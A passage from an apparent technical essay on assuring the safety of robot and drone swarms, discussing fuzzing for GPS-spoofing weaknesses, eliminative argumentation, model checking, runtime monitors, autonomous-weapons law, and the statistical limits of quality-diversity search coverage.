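Researchers who test single drones already look for varied tests as well as dangerous ones. The UAV Testing Competition began in 2024 and ran again in 2025 and 2026. According to *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026), entrants write software that places obstacles in a drone's path, and score points for how close the drone comes to an obstacle and how much their tests differ from one another. For drone swarms, illumination studies that vary the scenario are hard to find. The closest recent work is a fault search, which includes a good example of a search that found no faults and was misleading.

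In *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026) studied what happens when an attacker feeds one drone in a swarm a slightly false position. The other drones adjust to where they believe it is, which can make one of them hit something or get stuck. The cause is how the controller weighs its goals. A drone that gives enough weight to staying in formation can follow its misled neighbor into an obstacle.

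They tested two well-known controllers, Vicsek and Olfati-Saber, with 5, 10 or 15 drones and two sizes of position error. Without an attack, no mission had a collision. Vicsek had also flown on 30 real drones. They first built SwarmFuzzGraph, which ranks pairs of drones by how strongly one influences the other and then searches for an attack on the most promising pairs. When it found nothing on Olfati-Saber, they built SwarmFuzzBinary, which picks the pairs by observing how the drones react. Each figure below is the share of missions in which a tool found a weakness, averaged over the six combinations of swarm size and error.

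| Controller | SwarmFuzzGraph | SwarmFuzzBinary |
|---|---|---|
| Vicsek | 48.8% | 60.2% |
| Olfati-Saber | 0% | 86.5% |

Yao and colleagues describe SwarmFuzzGraph as reporting a mission as resilient if its search finds no weakness. It would therefore have passed every Olfati-Saber mission. In the same six combinations, SwarmFuzzBinary found weaknesses in 61% to 100% of missions, and under that search Olfati-Saber was the more vulnerable of the two controllers.

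Yao and colleagues blame SwarmFuzzGraph's model of influence, which did not fit every arrangement of drones, and its optimizer, which could overshoot the attack it was searching for. Neither problem reflects how safe the swarm was. The experiments ran entirely in simulation, without wind and with fixed obstacles, so the percentages may not carry over to real swarms. But both tools used the same simulator, so the simulator isn't the reason one of them found nothing.

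### Turning hazards into doubts

If a search that finds no hazards is hard to interpret, a map must support an assurance case in some other way. One candidate is eliminative argumentation, in which engineers build confidence by raising specific doubts and answering them.

In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013) call a possible reason to doubt an argument a "defeater" and distinguish three types. Their example is the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. A *rebutting* defeater contradicts the conclusion (Tweety is a penguin). An *undermining* defeater attacks the evidence (Tweety is really a bat). An *undercutting* defeater accepts the evidence but challenges whether the conclusion follows from it (Tweety belongs to a species that flies, but is too young to fly). If engineers have identified n defeaters and eliminated i of them, their confidence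 is "i out of n". Goodenough and colleagues stress that this is neither a fraction nor the probability that the claim is true.

Their main example resembles a map that shows no hazards. The claim is that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous, and part of the evidence is a log in which no user made an error. The log may be inaccurate, there may have been too few trials, and the users or the conditions of use may have been unusual. Two more doubts concern an expert review of the keypad. The engineers have eliminated four of these six doubts but still have to deal with the possibility of unusual users and conditions. On this view, a successful test is meaningless until someone can say which doubt it removes.

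A scenario map is a good source of doubts about a safety claim. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, gives the presence of a hazard as an example of something that would contradict a claim that a system is safe. Each collision on the map could contradict the claim in this way, and the map also shows the conditions that produced it.

Suppose the claim is that the patrol drones never collide in winds of up to 8 m/s, but 17 cells of the scenario map contain collisions within that limit. The engineer traces 12 of them to failed radios, four to an intruder that draws the drones together, and one to a gust at takeoff, which gives her three doubts about the claim. She changes the controller so that drones fly at separate heights when they lose contact, and finds no collisions when she reruns the 12 scenarios and several hundred similar ones. If she accepts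 that as an answer to the first doubt, her confidence is one out of three, and she still has to work on the intruder and the gust.

The count is a poor guide. If she had entered the 17 collisions separately, the same work would have given 12 out of 17. A second map might raise four new doubts and lower the fraction from one out of three to one out of seven, even though she would know more about the swarm. Goodenough and colleagues accept that the total is not very interesting and care more about which doubts remain.

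A map may always lack a hazard that the search missed. Finding more hazards doesn't remove that doubt, and may well strengthen it. Goodenough and colleagues list a similar doubt in the keypad case, that the engineers may not have identified all the relevant design errors.

Safety engineers disagree about how far to take this approach. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, start from the traditional assurance case, which argues positively from evidence and assumptions to a main claim. They use defeaters to record doubts and guard against confirmation bias, but don't base the whole argument on elimination. In *Indefeasible Assurance*, Rushby requires the finished argument to have no undefeated defeaters and says reviewers should validate it by looking for some. By that standard, a single unexplained collision inside the operating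 envelope is enough to block the case. If engineers only count doubts, the same collision lowers their confidence, and someone has to decide whether it is low enough to matter. A map that supplies doubts is useful under either approach.

### What an empty search is worth

People who favor mapping can reply that Dijkstra denied that tests can *show* the absence of bugs, and that evidence can support a claim without showing it to be true. If engineers search at length for collisions, using a method that usually finds them, and find none, they have presumably learned something. An assurance case argues that a system is *acceptably* safe, so weak evidence may have a place in it alongside stronger evidence.

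The reply is right if the search is well aimed, but that is hard to judge from the search's record on other controllers. In one test on the Vicsek controller with five drones, SwarmFuzzGraph found weaknesses in 49% of missions, compared with 8% for a random search. An engineer who then ran it on Olfati-Saber would have had good reason to trust the empty result. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), which compares automated searches for failures in learned controllers, finds that no single method covers all the blind spots and suggests combining several.

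The strength of the evidence from a search that finds no hazards therefore depends on how likely the search was to find one in *this* swarm if one existed. The engineer with the 17 collisions has some idea of this for failed radios, because the same search found 12 collisions involving them before she changed the controller. If it finds none afterwards, she has modest evidence that the change worked. She has no such record for a type of accident that the search has never found.

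## The view that assurance has to rest on other evidence

An engineer who can't tell how good her search is at finding accidents in her own swarm may prefer to base her case entirely on other evidence. She can specify in numbers what the swarm must and must not do, prove what she can about a mathematical model of it, keep records of how it performs in use, and fit the robots with limits that their controllers can't override. Dixon, Winfield and colleagues (2012) write that designers would ideally have a guarantee that the swarm does its task and shows no other, undesirable behavior.

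The researchers who developed these methods rely on other evidence instead of behavior maps, but they don't argue against the maps. The view that maps should take second place is an inference from their choice of evidence.

### Requirements first

AERoS, the safety process for the cloakroom swarm, starts from requirements. Engineers go through six stages and can return to earlier ones when they find a problem:

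1. They describe the swarm, its surroundings and its hazards.
2. They turn the hazards into numerical safety requirements.
3. They decide what data, test environments and measurements they need.
4. They create a controller, by hand or with a search algorithm, and test how well it does its job.
5. They verify the controller against the safety requirements.
6. They install it on the real robots and test it in realistic situations.

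The requirements cover breakdowns as well as normal operation. If half the wheels fail on half of the robots, the number of robots standing still must rise by less than 10%. The swarm must also work on floors that slope by up to 20 degrees, and each trained supervisor must monitor between 5 and 20 robots. Abeywickrama and colleagues choose the test method to suit the requirement. They recommend simulation or physical trials for wheel faults, because the physics of a faulty wheel is hard to model formally. For robots that stand still too long, they recommend a probabilistic model.

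In the last stage, engineers keep an Erroneous Behaviour Log of how they expect everyday use to differ from the tests and what the swarm might do differently as a result. One entry could concern the requirement that the swarm operate only where people carry devices that tell the robots where they are, which is the only requirement the team did not check in simulation. If a guest left her device in the pocket of the jacket she handed in, the robots would keep their distance from the jacket instead of from her.

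This approach depends on somebody having thought of the right requirements. The ring of robots around a guest was a hazard even though it satisfied all the limits on speed and distance. If a behavior map made in stage 4 or 5 contained such a ring, the engineers could go back to stage 2 and add a rule against it. But the map's runs could not replace the ordinary tests, because Abeywickrama and colleagues want every simulation repeated equally across all test environments, while MAP-Elites concentrates on variations of what it has already stored.

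### Checking every run of a small model

Model checking comes closer to a guarantee. An engineer writes the robots' rules as a finite set of states and possible moves. A program then examines every state the swarm can reach and checks whether a stated property holds. If it doesn't, the program can return the sequence of steps that leads to the violation. Because the check is exhaustive, Dijkstra's objection to testing doesn't apply within the model.

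In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015) checked the alpha algorithm, which is supposed to keep a group of robots together. Their robots move on a five-by-five grid that wraps around, so a robot leaving on the right comes back on the left. In the case they checked, two robots are in contact if they are at most one square apart. A robot in contact with another moves straight ahead. If it loses contact, it turns around and keeps going until it regains contact, then makes a random quarter turn. The property they checked is, roughly, that no robot permanently loses contact with the others.

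Suppose three robots start in column 1. Two happen to go east and one goes west.

| Step | Column of the pair | Column of the third robot | Squares apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

After the first step, the third robot has lost contact, so it turns around and heads east. The other two are still in contact with each other, so they keep heading east. All three now move at the same speed, so the third robot follows the others but never catches up. Dixon and colleagues had already found this failure in a swarm of three.

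Three robots barely count as a swarm, and a larger group might not have the problem. But checking each larger group size separately soon becomes impossible. The three-robot model has 177,243 states and the five-robot model has about 2.8 × 10³⁴. The program ran out of time on the seven-robot model.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio therefore built a model that stands for a swarm of any size. It tracks one robot exactly and, for the others, records only which states contain at least one robot, not how many. If the property holds in this model, it holds for every number of robots. A failure in the model is inconclusive, because the model also allows some moves that no actual group could make. The program then looks for a cutoff, a number of robots whose result also applies to every larger swarm. For the alpha algorithm, the cutoff was three, so adding more robots never removes the possibility that one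 gets left behind.

The method does not always give an answer, because some swarms have no cutoff. In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio avoid this problem by asking a narrower question, whether there is a number of robots above which a particular group behavior always appears. Their procedure for answering it always finishes. They applied it to another gathering method, the beta algorithm, again on a five by five grid. It gave a threshold of 16 robots, and they concluded that no swarm of 16 or more is certain to settle into one permanent cluster.

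A behavior map can't provide this kind of result. The patrol map describes 20 drones, and if the operator adds another, the engineer must either assume without evidence that the map still applies or make a new one.

These proofs show what *can* happen but not how often, so an operator can't use them to find out whether a robot gets left behind once an hour or once a century. Konur, Dixon and Fisher (2012), in *Analysing Robot Swarm Behaviour via Probabilistic Model Checking*, use models that include probabilities, which make it possible to answer such questions for a swarm of known size. For swarms of any size, Lomuscio and Pirovano, in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, point out that no procedure can settle every case, and they offer a procedure that works for some cases.

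### What the model leaves out

A proof applies to the model, and the claim that the model resembles the swarm needs a separate argument. The modelled alpha robots are identical, move at the same speed and have no way of avoiding collisions. In a real room, a wall would stop the endless chase. Kouvaros and Lomuscio acknowledge that only a small fraction of all possible swarms meet their conditions.

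Models that cover more realistic tasks often save effort by counting robots instead of tracking each one. Suppose each robot in the cloakroom is always in one of six states, such as searching, lifting a load or avoiding an obstacle. Twenty robots then have 6²⁰ combinations, or about 3.7 quadrillion. If the engineer records only how many robots are in each state, 53,130 combinations remain, which a computer can check easily. But the model then contains no information about where the robots are. Ten robots dodging one another all over the room are counted the same as ten doing so in front of the fire exit. *Provable Emergent Pattern Formation by a Swarm* (2018) warns that statistical models of a swarm are only as good as the statistical approximation.

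That paper takes the opposite approach and designs the robots' rules so that a proof is possible. The proof guarantees that, for any number of robots, the swarm never separates and its members never collide. Coppola (2021), in *Automatic Design of Verifiable Robot Swarms*, extends the idea to tasks such as foraging. He breaks the group's goal into conditions that each robot can sense for itself, then analyzes how a single robot moves between them, which takes much less computation than simulating the swarm.

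Such proofs need assumptions about what the robots can sense, and Coppola's own research shows how a swarm's motion can undermine those assumptions. He helped develop a way for tiny drones to locate one another by radio. It works in the dark and in cluttered spaces, but fails when drones move parallel to each other. Drones tend to move that way when they follow Reynolds's second rule, which is to match the heading and speed of their neighbors. If a proof that these drones never collide assumes that each one knows where its neighbors are, the proof would apply less as the drones got better at flocking.

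A scenario map would be useful here even to someone who trusts only proofs. The engineer could use the drones' alignment as one axis and look for the winds and starting positions in which they fly parallel for a long time. The map would show her where one of the proof's assumptions fails, though it wouldn't strengthen the proof.

### One cloakroom at four levels

Every method leaves something out, so an obvious response is to use several and see whether they agree. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, did this with five robots that fetch three loads in an arena 3.7 m wide. Each trial lasted 200 seconds, and they ran 1,000 in a simple simulator, ten in a detailed one and five with real robots. They also built formal models from both simulators' data and checked about 55 properties of these models with PRISM, a probabilistic model checker.

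The main requirement was that no robot enter a red zone in front of the fire exit and that no more than one enter the surrounding amber zone. The swarm broke this rule at every level. In the formal model based on the simple simulator, a robot was in the red zone in 14 of 200 time steps, compared with 46 in the model based on the detailed simulator. The averages below compare the detailed simulator with the real robots.

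| Time per 200-second trial | Detailed simulator | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

Abeywickrama and colleagues stress that the levels agree, which gives a developer good reason to spend money on a fix. But the test was easy, because the robots wandered at random and had no information about the exit. The tape marking the zones on the floor did not affect them, so it would have been surprising if they had stayed away from the exit. One proposed fix is a radio beacon there. Once the robots have it, the approach will face a harder test, because the levels would then have to agree that a swarm is *safe*.

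The size of the violation is less reassuring, because it grew with each step toward reality. If the rule had allowed a robot up to 60 seconds in the red zone, the swarm would have passed in the detailed simulator but failed with real robots. Some of the difference may be chance, since there were only ten simulated and five real trials. The cameras also sometimes lost track of a robot, once for 22.8 seconds.

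The formal models also aren't an independent check, because they inherit any flaws in the simulators. The team averaged the data over all the trials before building the models, which could hide a rare accident. The check was still useful because it showed that robots in the simple simulator spent more time avoiding obstacles than working. The team worried that they could end up dodging one another indefinitely.

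A scenario map could help engineers choose the real trials. The robots started from random positions, and five trials are unlikely to include the worst ones. An engineer could instead test the five starting positions that block the exit longest in simulation. She would learn more about how badly the swarm can perform, but less about how it usually behaves.

Only a record of actual use shows how the swarm usually behaves. The five real trials total less than 17 minutes, while the cloakroom's limit on hard collisions is set per day. Months of operation would provide that record, with real guests and real faults in their natural proportions. But nobody has it before the swarm goes into service, and it becomes less relevant if the controller or building changes. A map adds almost nothing to statistics on the swarm's usual behavior, because the search selects runs for being unusual.

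### A monitor that can overrule the controller

If nobody can show in advance that a controller is safe, engineers can still reduce the damage it can do. In runtime assurance, a separate monitor checks the robot's behavior while it works. When the robot is about to break a limit, the monitor takes over and does something simple, such as braking. The monitor is much smaller than the controller, so engineers have a better chance of proving that it works.

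*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) describes such a design for a robot that inspects rooms containing radioactive material. A safety program checks that the robot obeys its safety rules and corrects it if it doesn't, and the engineers use formal methods to verify that program. The paper reports on a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, where the evidence discussed included tests showing that a robot's safety system is independent of its AI.

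For example, two patrol drones might be on a collision course, each able to slow down by 1 m/s every second. At 4.2 m/s, each drone needs about 9 m to stop. If the monitors take half a second to react, they have to intervene when the drones are about 22 m apart. Twenty drones spread over the circle are roughly 40 m from one another, which leaves enough room. At 10 m/s, the monitors would have to intervene at 110 m, which is more than the radius of the circle, and they would interrupt the patrol constantly. The engineer would have to impose a lower speed limit, but she could then argue that these head-on collisions won't happen whatever the controller does, as long as the sensors and brakes work.

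The inspection robot works alone, however. A swarm can be in a dangerous state while every robot in it is behaving properly, and some of the cloakroom's rules would require a monitor to know about other robots. With a beacon at the fire exit, a robot could tell by itself that it was entering the red zone. To obey the amber rule, it would also have to know whether another robot was there. The rule that fewer than 10% of the robots may stand still is even harder to monitor. In a swarm of 20, only one robot may stand still at a time. If two stop at opposite ends of a large hall, each monitor would detect one stationary robot, which is allowed, even though the swarm is breaking the rule. AERoS lets robots exchange data with each other or with the operator's terminal only within 5 m.

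Faults make this worse. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a survey, describes work by Winfield and Nembrini, who found that in swarms running the alpha algorithm, a partial failure of one robot caused more trouble than a total failure. The algorithm's rules suggest why. A robot whose wheels have failed but whose radio works still counts as a neighbor, so robots that drift away from it turn back. It can hold the others in place without any of their monitors detecting a problem.

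There are ways around this, but all have drawbacks. A central monitor could watch the entire swarm, but it would need a reliable link to every robot, and the swarm would then depend on the monitor. The robots could pass along a count of stationary robots, but the count would arrive late and would be wrong if the group had split. The engineer could also make the individual limits strict enough to prevent problems in the group as a whole, but the swarm might then get little work done.

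Within this approach, behavior maps are most useful for designing monitors. A scenario map can give engineers examples of the group hazards a monitor should look for. Engineers could also replay the dangerous runs and check what each robot was sensing in the minute beforehand. If some local reading gave warning, a monitor on the robot might be enough; otherwise, the swarm needs a monitor with access to more information than any one robot has. Engineers should then rerun the search with the monitors switched on, because monitors act as additional rules for every robot and can produce emergent behavior of their own. For example, a monitor that makes one drone brake also affects the drones behind it.

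### Swarms that choose their own targets

A more radical position on weapons is that no evidence gathered before fielding can be enough. It rests on the law of war, which requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage they expect. Both judgments depend on the facts at the time of the attack. Suppose an armed version of the patrol swarm recognizes a truck that carries ammunition, and twenty minutes later the truck stops to pick up a family. An attack at that point might be unlawful even if the swarm behaved exactly as it did in every test. A better simulator or a longer proof would not help, because neither could establish in advance who would be in the truck when the swarm attacked.

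The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, draws a somewhat narrower conclusion. Since 2021 it has urged states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would allow others under restrictions, such as limits on their targets, the area and duration of their use, and the scale of force. Tests before fielding would still have a role, since somebody has to show that these weapons stay within their limits.

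The United States has replied that the existing law of war already covers such weapons, and that thorough testing, training and human judgment about when to use them can keep attacks lawful. It also argues that autonomy could spare civilians by making attacks more accurate. On this view, the commander makes the legal judgment when she launches the swarm, and she relies on test results to know what she is launching.

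The disagreement is largely about how long that judgment remains valid. A commander who sends the swarm against warships in open sea for ten minutes probably knows most of what matters. If she sends it over a town for ten hours, she can't know who will be on the streets by the end, however well she understands the swarm. The radical position is convincing for the town but looks too strong for the open sea.

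A behavior map can help show whether a swarm is predictable enough for a commander to judge if a future attack will be lawful, though it can't settle that question itself. If a slight change in the wind or the loss of one radio makes the swarm attack from a different direction or split up over a different street, a scenario map could show it, and the ICRC would have a concrete reason to call that swarm unpredictable. A map without such jumps would give the commander some support, but less than the jumps would give the ICRC.

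## Can a well-filled map show that no dangerous behavior remains?

A scenario map without collisions is reassuring only if the search would probably have found any that exist. The map's coverage, the share of its cells that are filled, doesn't measure how much of the swarm's possible behavior the search has examined, and no simple correction will make it do so. For example, the patrol map has 340 of its 400 cells filled, but this doesn't mean that the search has examined 85% of what the swarm can do. Developers will still be tempted to quote coverage as evidence of a thorough search, because it is one number and looks like a grade.

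### What 85% counts

Coverage depends on the grid as well as the swarm, so the engineer can change it without changing the drones. Suppose she merges the patrol map's cells into 100 blocks of two by two. A block is empty only if all four of its old cells were empty, so the 60 empty cells can make up at most 15 empty blocks. Coverage is then at least 85%, and it is 100% if every block contains a filled cell. If she instead divides each original axis into ten times as many intervals, she gets 40,000 cells, and 10,000 runs can fill at most a quarter of them.

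It is hard to tell whether an empty cell is impossible to fill or just hasn't been filled yet. The drones' turning radius rules out fast flight close to the center, but most empty cells have no such explanation. Software testers have the same difficulty with code that their tests never reach. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reachable Coverage* that nobody can decide in general whether a given piece of code is reachable, and that a precise and efficient way to do so would solve the problem of software verification. Likewise, an engineer who could say for certain which of the 60 empty cells are impossible would already have much of the proof she hoped to do without.

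Filled cells are also less informative than they look. The patrol search ran 10,000 simulations and kept 340, so it discarded almost 97% of its results, including any collisions in them. The engineer can easily reduce this loss by logging every run and checking the log for collisions. She still won't know about controllers that belong in a filled cell but that the search never tried.

### Lucky runs

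So far we have assumed that a controller does the same thing every time. In a simulation with gusts and sensor noise, its behavior varies between runs, which is why the Norwegian drone map shrank so much when Engebraaten and colleagues repeated the runs. Flageat and Cully (2023) studied this problem in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* on four simulated machines: an arm, a six-legged robot and two robots that learn to walk. They treat a controller's score and descriptors as distributions of possible values, and a single run gives one sample from each.

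MAP-Elites normally runs each controller only once, so a controller that had a lucky run tends to stay on the map. The search also keeps making near copies of stored controllers, which gives it more chances of a lucky run. Suppose a patrol controller makes drones collide in half of its runs, and a collision lowers the score. If the search tries ten near copies, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one will have no collision, and the map will keep that one. The cell then appears to hold a safe controller, but that controller will still cause collisions in about half of its runs.

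Flageat and Cully tested how much of a map was due to luck by running every stored controller another 512 times and rebuilding the map from the median results. On one of the walking robots, the rebuilt MAP-Elites map was worse than one made by generating every controller at random.

One remedy is to run each new controller several times before admitting it to the map, but this produced smaller maps on two of the four tasks. Flageat and Cully attribute the smaller maps to a lack of exploration, because the method discards controllers that are unreliable at first but could be useful starting points for better ones. Two other approaches did better. Deep-Grid, which keeps several controllers in each cell and lets a new one replace any of them, did best on three tasks. The other approach admits doubtful controllers but repeatedly re-tests every controller on the map, and it did best on the hardest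 task.

These methods estimate typical performance, but a safety engineer cares about rare disasters. A controller could crash in 200 of 512 runs and still have a median run that ends safely. If a controller causes a collision once in 20 runs on average, ten runs have a 60% chance of including none, and the engineer needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. Testing all 340 stored controllers this way takes about 20,000 runs, twice as many as the original search. For a collision that happens once in 1,000 runs, testing them all takes about a million runs.

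When a scenario map keeps the worst result in each cell, chance can make a scenario look more dangerous than it usually is. The map fills with rare accidents, some of which might happen only once in 1,000 repeats of the same scenario. Overstating danger is safer than understating it, but the engineer still has to repeat the runs to learn which accidents deserve attention first.

### What the theory guarantees

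If each run has at least some fixed chance p of landing in a given cell, the search will eventually fill that cell, after at most 1/p runs on average. This is a weak guarantee, which purely random sampling also gives. If p is one in a billion, the wait at the speed of the Norwegian simulations would average about nine years.

In the 2019 paper *Novelty search*, Doncieux and colleagues assert that, in the long run, novelty search behaves like uniform random sampling of the possible behaviors. This would be useful, because picking controllers at random tends to produce similar behaviors. But the claim describes a search that goes on indefinitely, so an engineer can't use it to determine whether 10,000 runs are enough.

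Wiegand's *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge* gives a more concrete result for simplified versions of the algorithm. Their archives converge to an ε-net, a set of points that are at least a minimum distance apart and that leave no possible behavior farther than ε from one of them. Suppose speed is the only measurement and ε is 0.5 m/s. An archive with entries at 4.0 and 4.8 m/s then has an entry within ε of every speed in between. If the drones collide only when they fly at 4.3 to 4.5 m/s, the archive can be an ε-net without containing a collision.

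Convergence can also fail in practice. In *BR-NS*, Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2021) warn that a novelty search can start cycling through behaviors it has already seen, which keeps it from reaching new ones. The choice of distance measure also matters. Salehi and colleagues (2022) ran novelty search without an archive on a test problem whose behaviors lie along a spiral. Neighboring turns of a spiral are close together in a straight line, even if they are far apart along the curve. Behaviors near the middle therefore got low novelty scores, and the search covered the whole spiral only when it measured distance along the curve. Someone who maps a swarm doesn't know the shape of its behaviors beforehand, so she can't be sure her distance measure is suitable.

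The firmest results for MAP-Elites concern small mathematical problems. In *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (2023), Bossek and Sudholt analyze a simple version of the algorithm on problems whose candidate solutions are strings of zeros and ones. One problem is to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. If the descriptor is the number of separate pieces in the network, MAP-Elites finds the answer in an expected time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. This descriptor suits the problem unusually well, since adding one link joins two pieces and moves the solution to the next cell. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) proves an advantage over a conventional evolutionary algorithm on two further classes of problem. It also describes the theory as far behind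 the use of these algorithms and cites only two earlier studies of their running time.

A similar problem for the patrol swarm shows that a guarantee of full coverage can provide little assurance. Suppose the engineer varies only which of the 20 radios have failed, and her only descriptor is the number of failed radios. The map then has 21 cells, from 0 to 20. The search starts with all radios working. In each run, it picks a filled cell at random, takes the stored combination, and switches one randomly chosen radio from working to failed or back. When cells 0 to i are filled, the search picks cell i with a chance of 1 in i + 1, and then fails one more radio with a chance of (20 − i)/20. Filling the next cell therefore takes 20(i + 1)/(20 − i) runs on average. Summed over i from 0 to 19, this gives about 1,110 runs for the whole map.

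Coverage then reaches 100%, and the engineer can prove that it will. But the radios can fail in 1,048,576 combinations, and the search has tried about 0.1% of them. The cell for ten failed radios represents 184,756 combinations and stores one. If only one of those combinations makes the drones collide, the full map will almost certainly not contain it.

### Small hazards and long clean records

The share of the scenario space that a hazard occupies matters more than the number of filled cells. Suppose drones collide only if the wind speed, the wind direction, the intruder's bearing and the time a certain radio fails each fall within a particular tenth of their range. If the engineer samples all four uniformly and independently, one scenario in 10,000 meets these conditions. A fifth condition of the same kind reduces this to one in 100,000.

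If a hazard fills a share p of the space, one run misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of scenarios that are hazardous | Chance that 10,000 random runs all miss | Runs needed for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 3,000,000 |

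A directed search can be more likely than random sampling to find a hazard if near misses surround it. For example, if the gap between two drones shrinks as the wind approaches the dangerous direction, a search that rewards small gaps will move toward the collision. But if the gap looks normal until all the conditions are met at once, the search has no signal to guide it. It can then do worse than random sampling, because it spends its runs on other scenarios with smaller gaps.

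The same formula gives the upper limit of 0.03% per mission on the collision rate after 10,000 independent runs without a collision, provided the conditions in those runs occur in the same proportions as in real use. For n such runs, the limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than the limit, n runs would all be collision-free less than 5% of the time.

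If the collision rate is as high as 0.03% per mission, the chance of at least one collision over 1,000 missions is 26%. To get that chance below 1%, the engineer needs to show that the rate is at most about one in 100,000 per mission, which takes 300,000 runs without a collision. At the speed of the Norwegian simulations, that is about a day of computing. This is probably feasible, so the main difficulty is making sure the runs are of the right kind.

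The runs behind a controller map are not independent trials of one controller, because each run tests a different controller. Ten thousand clean runs therefore provide only one clean mission for each of 10,000 controllers. A scenario map does keep the controller fixed, but MAP-Elites makes new scenarios by altering stored ones, so many of the runs are related. Five hundred variations on one crosswind give the engineer much less information than 500 missions drawn separately.

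The runs also don't match the proportions of real missions. Suppose nine missions in ten take place in light wind, but light wind takes up only a tenth of the cells and gets a tenth of the runs. The most common kind of mission then gets only 1,000 runs. Even if those runs were independent and otherwise typical, the rule of three would give a limit of 0.3% for light wind, ten times the 0.03% that 10,000 runs seem to support. She could try to correct for this by weighting each run, but she would then need to know how likely the search was to generate each scenario, and that probability changes with every cell the search fills.

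It is easier to keep two sets of runs. The engineer uses the search to look for dangerous behavior, fixes what she finds, and then runs a fresh set of random missions with the final controller. The random runs support the limit, as long as the mix of missions stays as she assumed. If they reveal a collision and she changes the controller again, she has to start the count over.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

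The rule of three works only for hazards that software can recognize, such as collisions. An engineer may also want to know how likely the swarm is to do something she has not seen before. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed a method for estimating this while breaking the German navy's Enigma ciphers in the Second World War. Ecologists use it to estimate how many animals in a habitat belong to species they haven't caught yet.

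The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is n₁/n, where n is the number of observations and n₁ is the number of kinds that turned up exactly once. An observation would have been new if it had come after all the others exactly when its kind turned up once. So n₁/n is the share of past observations that would have been new in this sense, which makes it a reasonable guess at the chance that the next one will be.

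Suppose the engineer runs 10,000 random missions with one patrol controller and counts how many land in each cell of the map. If 25 cells have exactly one mission each, she estimates a 0.25% chance that the next mission will land in a cell she has never seen. For collisions, the rule of three already gives her a tighter limit of 0.03%. The 0.25% estimate is useful for dangers she hasn't thought to define, provided they show up as a new combination of measurements. A mission with a danger that no descriptor registers would land in a familiar cell, and the estimate would not include it.

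Böhme brought this idea to software testing in *STADS* (2018), where the kinds are pieces of program code that a test can reach. It became a tool for deciding when to stop fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it fails. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) explains why its answer is cautious. The chance that the next input reveals a new bug can't be larger than the chance that it reaches new code, which can't be larger than the average number of new pieces of code it reaches.

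With software, the gap between these quantities can be huge. In an example by Lee and Böhme, the 100th test enters a rarely visited part of a program and reaches about 1,000 new pieces of code at once. The estimate jumps from 0.04 to more than 10, which can't be a probability because it exceeds 1. They suggest counting the tests that reached something no other test did, rather than the things reached, which gives 3 in 100. This problem doesn't arise when each swarm mission lands in exactly one cell. It would return if the engineer logged a list of events for every mission, because one bad gust could split the swarm, cause a near miss and break a radio link.

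All this assumes that the tests are independent draws from the same source. Many modern fuzzers violate this assumption because they keep any input that reaches new code and alter it to make further inputs, much as MAP-Elites does with scenarios. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the ordinary estimates are then systematically and substantially too low. They call the cause adaptive bias, meaning that the chance of finding a given error rises during the search. An engineer who stops when the estimate reaches her limit might need to test for orders of magnitude longer.

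The patrol swarm could show the same effect. Suppose the search can reach a certain collision only by altering one particular scenario with nine failed radios. Until the search has stored that scenario, no run can find the collision. Once it is stored, each run has a 1 in 340 chance of picking it from the 340 filled cells and a 1 in 100 chance that altering it produces the collision, or 1 in 34,000 overall. An estimate based on the earlier runs can't include this increase.

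Correcting for the bias has proved hard. Lee and Böhme compared three estimators meant for adaptive fuzzing on eight programs. One was too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program, and typically by about 2,600. The other two were too high, which is the safer error, typically by factors of about 70 and 30. A swarm search may behave better or worse than a fuzzer, but an engineer who applies the plain formula to a MAP-Elites log has no good reason to trust the result.

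Even with a perfect correction, the estimate would give the chance that the next *test* reveals something new, and a test generated by a search is closer to what an enemy might do than to a typical mission. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes that a security assessor use Good-Turing to estimate the chance that an attacker, with no more resources and no better fuzzer than the assessor has, finds a weakness the assessor missed. A military reviewer could make the same estimate for an opponent who searches for ways to make a swarm fail, but she would have to assume that the opponent's search is no better than hers.

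### Different searches, different gaps

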